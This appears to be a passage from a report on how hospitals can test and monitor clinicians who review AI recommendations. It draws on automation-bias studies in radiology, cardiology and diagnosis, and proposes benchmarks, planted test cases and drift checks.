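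The correct answers must be established carefully. In the aortic stenosis study, two independent experts read every scan, a third joined them when they disagreed, and the researchers replaced eight scans on which the experts could not reach a conclusion. Treatment decisions are harder to mark because several answers may be reasonable, but experts can still write cases and agree on how to score them. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 practising physicians answered five such cases, which required them to balance tests and treatments while managing risk.

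The choice of test cases matters as much as how they are marked. Severe aortic stenosis usually produces a large pressure difference across the valve, called a high gradient. In some patients the gradient stays low even though the valve is just as narrow. Without AI, the cardiologists recognised 94.0% of the severe cases with a high gradient but only 66.4% of those with a low one. A test of only typical cases would have missed this weakness.

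#### Knowledge of the system's failure modes

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* points out that clinicians train for years in medicine but not in computation. Yet hospitals expect clinicians to understand algorithmic decisions well enough to override them.

Much of what a reviewer needs to know is practical. The software in the aortic stenosis study uses measurements that staff took, not the ultrasound images themselves, and its makers deliberately excluded measurements of the channel just below the valve. A mistake in those can mislead a cardiologist but can't affect the software's result. A wrong blood velocity could affect both the cardiologist's judgment and the software's result, so agreement between them would prove little. The software also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases as probably severe, which a cardiologist should know before she reports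 a borderline scan.

To test this knowledge, a hospital can show the reviewer a set of recommendations, including some with the kinds of error the product makes and some for patients outside the group it was designed for. The reviewer should explain why she accepts or rejects each one, because someone who correctly rejects a recommendation for the wrong reason might not reject a similar one later.

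Individual reviewers cannot detect some failures. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse or doctor sees one alert at a time and cannot work out such rates. The hospital has to measure them and tell its staff. Otherwise, a test of what reviewers know about the system would only show that nobody had told them.

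#### Weighing values with the patient

A written exam can test whether a clinician knows the risks of a blood thinner, but not whether she can discuss them with a frightened patient. To assess that, an examiner has to watch her talk with a real patient or an actor, which is how medical schools already assess other communication skills.

One useful version of the test has two actors play patients with the same medical facts but different wishes. One patient dreads a stroke, and the other dreads hospitals and wants as few drugs as possible. If the clinician explains the options in the same words and reaches the same plan both times, she has probably not taken their wishes into account. The examiner can also ask each actor afterwards to explain the choice and its main risks, which shows whether the clinician made herself understood. This takes more staff time than scoring written cases, and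 examiners may disagree about what a good conversation sounds like.

### What experience protects against

Hospitals could avoid much of this testing if experienced clinicians reliably caught the system's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion used to help decide what happens to the patient next. Beside each image they saw a grade that they believed came from an AI system. This grade was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

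In a newer experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases and two breast radiologists checked them. Each case described the scan findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents graded each case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

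| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, BI-RADS grade | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, choice of next step | | |
| Residents in years 1–3 (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
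| Residents in years 4–5 (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made no difference. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then graded more than half the mammograms incorrectly.

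The size of these effects is uncertain. The very experienced group had only five members, and Sánchez notes that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases. Neither experiment compared these results with unaided reading, so the falls in accuracy combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

Residents in their fourth and fifth years resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years of experience, most likely because the residents had an easier task. They read a description of the findings, so they had to interpret the findings but did not have to spot them on an image. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. A low cancer estimate is easy to reject when the text describes an irregular mass with spiky edges, but much harder to reject when the reader has only a faint shadow on an image to check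 it against.

All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast radiology, so their advantage may have come from that practice more than from their years in training. The experiment can't separate the two.

A study of brain scans also found that experience helped. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the result doesn't show whether experts would find an aneurysm that the software had missed.

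#### When the right action hides a lack of skill

The residents' results on cancer cases show that an AI system can hide a lack of skill. When the AI estimate was correct, the junior residents chose the right next step in 92.0% of these cases, slightly more often than the senior residents, but gave the right BI-RADS grade in only 44.0%. A supervisor who looked only at their choice of next step would have thought them ready to work alone, but when the estimate was wrong, they chose the right step in 48.0% of cases. Teaching these residents about AI errors would not be enough, because many of them could not classify a cancer even with correct advice.

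Conversely, in 19.4% of the cases where residents graded the findings correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still followed the AI when choosing the next step, even though their own grading was evidence that it was wrong. A competence test should therefore record both the clinician's diagnosis and what she would do next.

#### Rejecting correct advice

Experienced clinicians can also dismiss a system that is right. In the second part of the aortic stenosis study, the same five cardiologists received training material on the software and then read scans with its results on the screen. By the end, each had read all 200 scans both with and without AI. The software had flagged all 100 severe cases.

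The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, so they still missed about 16 in every 100 when the software displayed the answer. The study's main measure, how well the cardiologists separated severe cases from the others, rose from 0.865 to 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064). None of the cardiologists accepted the software's recommendations consistently.

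Playford and colleagues suggest that long-established reporting habits explain this, particularly among the most experienced cardiologists. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference between more and less experienced cardiologists was not statistically significant, and it depended heavily on one cardiologist, certified for more than five years, who did not improve with AI. When the researchers excluded this cardiologist, the improvement among the other four became significant. But they did this after seeing the results, and excluding the cardiologist who gained least will nearly always make a tool look better.

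The cardiologists also had some reason to doubt the flags. A cardiologist who accepted every flag would have found all the severe cases but also reported 18 moderate ones as severe. Doctors often need further tests to tell whether a low-gradient case is severe, and the study did not provide them. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study, employs one of the study's authors and pays consulting fees to two others.

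The software did significantly improve the cardiologists' decisions about which patients needed further investigation, and they took 24% less time per scan. A cardiologist who won't call a case severe but orders another test may still protect the patient, which is another reason to evaluate clinicians' actions as well as their diagnoses.

The studies suggest that experience helps a clinician reject advice that plainly conflicts with what she can see, especially if she practises that exact task. It helps less when the finding is subtle. It doesn't ensure that she will accept correct advice that contradicts her impression, and it can't help her detect failures that show up only across thousands of patients. DiMe reports that AI assistance improves accuracy in some cases and reduces it in others, with no reliable way to predict which clinicians will benefit. Years in practice are therefore a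 poor substitute for testing the clinicians who will review the AI's advice.

### Whether training in AI helps

Hospitals could instead teach clinicians how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

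In a trial in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted it. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

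Three physicians scored the quality of the reasoning in the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given recommendations with planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval in the preprint of 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

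These averages probably understate the harm done by each error, because they appear to cover all six cases, and three of those contained no planted error. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those three, a 14-point gap overall means a gap of about 28 points on the cases with errors.

However, the physicians were diagnosing fictional patients, so nobody would suffer if they were wrong. Errors were also planted in half the cases, which is more than a hospital should tolerate from a working product, and they may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself. The trial included 44 physicians from one country, so it can show that trained doctors are vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence of how vulnerable doctors elsewhere would be.

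#### Why the trial cannot show that training is useless

As Sánchez points out, every physician in this trial had taken the AI training course. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the training works.

The trial's results do not show whether the course reduced the harm from planted errors. Trained physicians lost 14 points when given those errors. If untrained physicians would have lost 30, the course cut the harm by more than half. If they would also have lost 14, the course had no effect. If they would have lost only five, perhaps because they distrusted the chatbot and seldom opened it, the course increased the harm.

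To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups: trained physicians given sound AI advice, trained physicians given flawed advice, and two groups of untrained physicians, one given each kind of advice. The groups with sound advice are necessary because a course might just teach physicians to distrust all AI advice, in which case they would make fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right.

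An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared physicians trained to use language models, some with access to one and some without. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups had received the training, so the difference measures the value of having the model, although the paper presents it as evidence of a critical need for AI education.

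Comparing this result with trials elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 physicians that did not test training. Access to GPT-4 hardly changed their diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without). The much larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to the course, because the physicians there scored 42.6% without AI and so had far more room to improve.

In the earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Even trained physicians can evidently fail to benefit from good advice, as well as follow bad advice. The trial's summary does not show whether they rejected correct suggestions or never asked for them.

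A general course can teach a physician that language models make confident mistakes, but it can't tell her which of today's six recommendations contains one. To find the mistake, she needs either clinical knowledge of the disease or knowledge of where the product fails. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tried warning cues, which change the review step instead of training the physician.

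Some medical schools are teaching students about AI early in their training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and completed an exercise using a chatbot. Students at that stage have seen few patients, so they may learn that a chatbot can be wrong long before they can recognize its errors.

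### What professional bodies ask for

AMIA proposes that people with expertise relevant to the decision should have real power at four points: when developers design a tool, when clinicians use it, when a hospital approves it, and when someone monitors and updates it. This division of labour is sensible because the doctor who reviews the blood thinner recommendation doesn't need to know how to detect drift in the software's performance, as long as someone else in the hospital does and can act on it.

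AMIA also wants suppliers to disclose where a tool's training data came from and to state its intended use, limitations and risks. It wants the tools labelled like drugs, with indications and contraindications. For the blood thinner software, a label might warn that the makers had not tested it in people who fall often. A doctor could apply that warning to this patient immediately, which she could not do with a general lecture on machine learning.

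DiMe's report for an American Medical Association meeting on the physician's role says clinicians must be able to tell whether an AI system is operating within its validated use, recognise unreliable outputs and decide how much weight to give them for a particular patient. These skills are mostly for handling the system's failures, and they depend on clinical skill. A doctor who can't estimate a patient's bleeding risk can't judge how much weight the software's estimate deserves.

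Neither proposal amounts to an assessment. AMIA sets no examination, pass mark or retest date, and DiMe lists skills without explaining how a hospital would measure them. AMIA asks the US government to fund a programme to study how people and AI work together in patient care. The topics it lists include privacy, documentation burden and checking for invented facts, but not whether reviewers can judge the decisions they approve.

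A hospital that adopts these proposals therefore has to design its own test. For the blood thinner software, it could ask each reviewing doctor to assess one set of past patients without AI and another with AI recommendations that include known errors. The doctor would then discuss the treatment choice with an actor playing a patient. Doctors who pass could approve recommendations alone, while the others would work with a colleague who has the skills they lack. The hospital should repeat the test periodically, because doctors' unaided skill can fade when software does much of the work, and after any major update, because the new version may fail in different ways.

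## Measuring whether the clinician catches the system's errors

A doctor who passes a competence test has shown that she can recognise a wrong recommendation when she knows someone is testing her. In clinic she may be rushed, and after months of good recommendations she may have stopped checking. A hospital therefore also has to measure how many of the software's errors she misses at work, and decide beforehand what result would count as success.

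### Two benchmarks

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two benchmarks for human oversight. The clinician and the AI together should perform better than the AI alone (the AI benchmark) and no worse than clinicians working without the AI (the clinician benchmark).

Which benchmark matters depends on the alternative to having a clinician review the software's output. If the software could run by itself, the AI benchmark shows whether adding a reviewer improves on its results. If the hospital would otherwise not use the software, the clinician benchmark shows whether patients are at least as well off as before.

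A simple model shows when a reviewer meets each benchmark. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. It covers a yes/no decision, where every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. It needs three quantities:

- e is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- d is the error-detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
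- f is the wrong-override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision.

The reviewer leaves some of the AI's errors in place and adds some of her own, so:

joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong outputs (d = 50%) and wrongly change 4% of the correct ones (f = 4%). Without the software, the same clinicians are wrong in 12% of cases.

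| AI's error rate | AI errors left in place | Errors the reviewer adds | Joint error | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than clinicians alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% | No | Yes |
| 10% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 15.5% | Yes | No |

When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 10 of them but spoils 39 correct outputs, so patients would get fewer wrong decisions if she accepted every output. The errors she removes equal the errors she adds when the AI's error rate is e = f/(d + f), or about 7.4%, where d is the share of AI errors she corrects and f is the share of correct outputs she spoils. Once the AI's error rate passes about 17.4%, the joint error rate exceeds 12% and clinicians would do better without the software. The clinician and the AI together outperform both the AI alone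 and the clinician alone only when the AI's error rate is between those two values.

When an AI is very accurate, a reviewer can add more errors by overriding correct outputs than she removes by catching wrong ones. At an AI error rate of 2%, a reviewer who caught every wrong output would still add 39 errors per 1,000 cases, nearly twice as many as the AI makes. Halving her wrong overrides would prevent about 20 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 10 for perfect detection.

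Schlicker and colleagues' suggestion that oversight may count as successful if it meets either benchmark is too lenient. In the bottom row of the table, review passes the AI benchmark only because the AI is so poor, and patients are worse off than before the hospital bought it. In the top row, a hospital might still want the reviewer because she discusses the decision with the patient and takes responsibility for it, but it should know that her review adds 29 errors per 1,000 cases.

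The model counts all errors as equally harmful, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for missed disease and for false alarms. It also treats d and f as fixed, but both may change as the software gets better or worse. Schlicker and colleagues ran an experiment in which the software got much worse.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Schlicker and colleagues recruited 48 people to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each one as normal or abnormal. An AI system appeared to recommend an answer for each sound, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control the errors. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy when its developers validated it.

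The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring clinicians to record a judgement before they see the system's output is called cognitive forcing. It also let the researchers measure how well people did without help.

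#### Accuracy fell with the AI

Across both groups, participants classified 81.5% of sounds correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last.

In the first block, the AI alone would have made one error and scored 90%. Participants averaged nearly 1.9 errors, so they failed the AI benchmark. These figures also limit how often participants could have been wrong about sounds the AI got right. That rate would be almost 10% if they had all repeated the AI's mistake, and 21% if they had all caught it. In the model above, rates like these put the break-even point at 17% or higher, so these participants could improve only on an AI that was wrong more than about one time in six.

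The results reversed in the other three blocks, where participants did better than the AI (passing the AI benchmark) but worse than people who classified the sounds without it (failing the clinician benchmark). Passing the AI benchmark is uninformative in the last block because the AI is always wrong there, so one correct answer is enough to pass.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the error-detection rate. Participants corrected 58.3% of the errors, while guessing at random on each sound would correct about 50%.

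#### Answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer to resist its errors better. In the last block, these participants scored 52.1%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6%. The change in results across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the difference in the last block alone is less certain. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for that difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

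Many participants who answered first and then saw a contradictory recommendation evidently gave up correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI dropped significantly only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

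Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

#### How far the result extends

The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and only 11 were experienced physicians. The study found no effect of experience on the results, although a group of 11 is too small to rule one out. Few of the participants were cardiologists, and on average they rated their own skill with a stethoscope as middling.

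The AI also failed in an unusual way, going from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 sounds. This gave participants little time to notice the failure but made it far more blatant than most real ones. The wrong recommendations are a likelier cause of the poor scores in the last block than tiredness or the mismatched pictures. Participants who answered first heard the same sounds with the same pictures, and their unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly.

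In a real clinic, a doctor could examine the patient, read the notes or order an ultrasound, but she would have other patients waiting. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

### Learning from what happens to patients

Participants in the heart sound experiment had only the sounds to help them tell when the AI was wrong. Clinicians often learn later how their patients fared, which should help them recognise bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether it does.

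The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the 60 patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians saw the patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

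| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
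| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment the drug worked, but physicians withheld it from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. Their average rating of the drug for those patients was almost exactly right, and the favourable label led them to overrate it for everyone else. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but physicians thought it worked in both groups and worked better in the patients with the AI's favourable label.

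Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw how only three fared without the drug, too few to judge its effect. Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen roughly 13 of them recover anyway.

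In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely the physicians followed the labels. If that holds in practice, a hospital can't find the reviewers most at risk by asking them how much they trust the software.

The task was artificial in that physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could have been sensible, since medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications. That explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the final ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so the effect may come from labels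 in general and not from AI.

A hospital that wants its clinicians to learn from outcomes should therefore tabulate the outcomes for them. A table of recovery rates by label, with and without treatment, would have made it easy to see that the drug was useless.

### Trials without planted errors

Like the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, both experiments included many more errors than a working product should make. Such studies show that clinicians can fail to notice bad advice, but not how often this harms patients when the software is mostly right.

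In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 hardly changed physicians' diagnostic scores. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with GPT-4 therefore met the clinician benchmark but fell far short of the AI benchmark. The scores measured the quality of reasoning, so we can't use them to calculate the error-detection or wrong-override rate.

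*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which also found that clinicians and large language models together did not reliably outperform whichever of the two was better alone. This finding is an average, so a hospital may get a different result if its clinicians are much better or worse than the software, or make different mistakes from it.

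#### A chatbot that interviews patients first

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat reassuring results from a trial in two hospitals in western China. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before they see a specialist, then writes the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with a helper or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

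Tao and colleagues also checked whether the 111 specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. Using 876 sets of notes, they trained a program to distinguish notes that specialists wrote with a PreA report from those they wrote without one. It did no better than chance (P = 0.81). The specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments with and without the chatbot.

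Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt the chatbot's content directly, but the trial's design weakens that claim. To prevent copying, the researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. A hospital that put the same report in the electronic record, next to an empty box for the diagnosis, might get a different result.

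Similar notes are also weak evidence about whether the specialists caught errors. Nobody planted errors in the reports or established which of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, so the trial can't show how many wrong ones the specialists caught. The reports clearly conflicted with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases. In roughly a quarter of cases or more, the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank. The trial does show that doctors can read an AI's suggestions before a consultation without any detectable change in what they write.

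#### Patient outcomes

Catching more errors matters because it should improve patients' health, but few studies check whether it does. The Kenyan trial suggests that a clinician and an AI could pass both benchmarks for diagnosis while patients benefited little, for example because the right drug was out of stock.

Hospitals can rarely look up whether clinicians catch the errors of the product they are buying. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and published papers for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search would have missed trials that companies neither registered nor published, but hospitals can't consult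 those either.

### Errors that the clinician and the AI share

A clinician can most easily correct errors that she would not have made herself. If she and the AI both misread a faint shadow on a scan, her review will not catch the error. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the clinician and the AI are wrong about the same case.

Amoei and colleagues propose measuring this before the hospital adopts a tool. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without the AI, and the AI diagnoses the same cases from the same information. Experts then mark both against an agreed standard. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

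| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about seven cases. Both are wrong in 15, about twice as many, so the clinicians and the AI tend to err on the same cases.

The table also gives a rough upper limit for the error-detection rate. Of the 75 cases the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone got 60 right, or 80%. Suppose the same clinicians later review the AI's outputs and catch only half of its errors. Most of the 30-point gap probably comes from seeing the AI's answer or from having less time, so more training in the clinical task would do little to close it. The limit is rough because an unexpected answer from the AI may prompt a clinician to look again and find her own mistake.

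#### Why errors overlap

Some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. In breast screening, the cancers that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

Physicians and language models may differ enough to help each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which errors varied more across physicians and models than across different models. On that evidence, a hospital that wants an independent check on a language model should prefer a physician to a second model.

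But a clinician and an AI can lose any independence when one sees the other's answer. In another trial, an AI gave its diagnosis either before or after the clinician. Among 58 sampled cases, the AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. If a doctor includes her own diagnosis when she asks the AI for a second opinion, the AI may repeat it.

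#### The cost of the audit

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital would have to examine more cases or restrict the tool's use. They calculate that a clinician and an AI whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases, which few hospitals can pay experts to judge.

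That makes the limit impractical as a rule for most purchases, but the four counts are still useful. From even a few hundred cases, a hospital could learn that most shared errors involve, say, patients with kidney disease, and then avoid using the software for those patients. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

A hospital can collect data on both the AI's outputs and clinicians' unaided decisions through silent deployment, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes as running the tool in the background without showing anyone its outputs. Staff then compare the outputs with what happened to the patients.

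The weeks before launch are also the best time to record how well clinicians do the task without the system. Their unassisted skill may fade after launch, which would make a benchmark based on it easier to meet. The hospital should therefore keep comparing later results with the original figure.

### Monitoring after deployment

#### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are a poor measure of whether clinicians' review works, although they are the easiest thing to count once a tool is in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists them among the things to monitor after deployment.

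Two reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each reviewer overrides 50, a rate of 5%. The first overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs, so no errors remain. The second overrides 50 at random. On average, she corrects two or three wrong outputs and changes 47 or 48 correct ones to wrong ones, which leaves about 95 errors, compared with 50 from the AI alone.

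High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These rates may mean that the alerts were useless or that clinicians ignored useful ones.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a 67-year-old who has heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes hospital admission for heart failure less likely. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it, so he overrides the software and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of the software's recommendations.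 The log records two acceptances and one override, but only the experienced doctor's response is much evidence of whether the recommendation was good.

Clinicians may override the system because they know something that is missing from the record, disagree with the recommendation, lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry the recommendation out. The log doesn't record which of these applied, so sorting overrides by cause requires inferring the reason from patterns or asking the clinician.

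Misjudging why doctors override a recommendation is especially risky if the software learns from overrides. If 35 out of 50 family doctors refuse a correct recommendation because they feel unsure how to carry it out, the software may stop making it, even though the doctors needed help carrying it out. Singh and colleagues work for the company Altitude and developed these ideas in its operations, but they have not yet published tests of the framework.

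A sudden change in the override rate can still be worth investigating. If a reviewer who used to override 6% of outputs has overridden none for a month, the software may have improved or she may have stopped checking them. To find out, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong.

#### Planted test cases

Measuring the wrong-override rate takes fairly little expert review, because an independent expert needs to check only the overrides, of which there are 50 in the example above. The error-detection rate takes much more, because experts also have to look for missed errors among the outputs that the reviewer accepted. To find 96 errors, they have to judge about 1,920 cases if 5% of outputs are wrong, or 4,800 if 2% are wrong.

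A hospital can plant errors in a clinician's work instead of searching for them. It takes past cases with known answers, attaches incorrect outputs, and mixes them into her ordinary cases. The share she corrects is an estimate of how often she catches the system's errors.

The number of planted cases needed follows from the usual formula for estimating a percentage. For a detection rate near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way and 95% confidence:

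n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If a reviewer catches 48 of 96 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Narrowing the margin of error from ten points to five requires about 384 cases. At six minutes per case, she needs just under ten hours to review 96 cases. If she receives two a week, she will need almost a year to finish them.

A department can get an answer sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but an average can hide differences between reviewers as large as those among the cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study. The department could use the pooled figure to judge the overall arrangement and send extra cases to anyone whose early results look poor.

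Planted cases are informative only if reviewers treat them like real ones:

- The errors should be ones that the product makes, including findings it fails to flag. A set of absurd recommendations would make everyone look vigilant.
- Some of the planted past cases should have correct outputs. Otherwise, a reviewer who recognises an old case knows that the output is wrong.
- Errors should remain rare. If every fifth output is a planted error, reviewers will look harder than they do on an ordinary day.
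- The system must stop a planted case before it leads to a real prescription or appointment.

Staff should know that the hospital plants cases, but not which ones, because discovering a secret test would damage trust. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to advice, suggested a library of selected cases to teach clinicians a system's strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could build one library for both teaching and testing, as long as it keeps the test cases out of the lessons.

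#### Watching the software itself

Planted cases measure how well the reviewer catches errors, but the software can also start to perform worse, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. The heart sound experiment suggests that reviewers may not notice, and Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes.

A modest sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the software is normally wrong in 5% of cases. Each month, experts check 100 randomly chosen outputs, and the hospital investigates if they find ten or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 5%, chance would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate rose to 15%, the check would detect the change in the first month about 94% of the time. A rise from 5% to 7% would usually take several months to detect, so a hospital that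 wants to catch small changes sooner needs a larger sample or has to combine results from several months.

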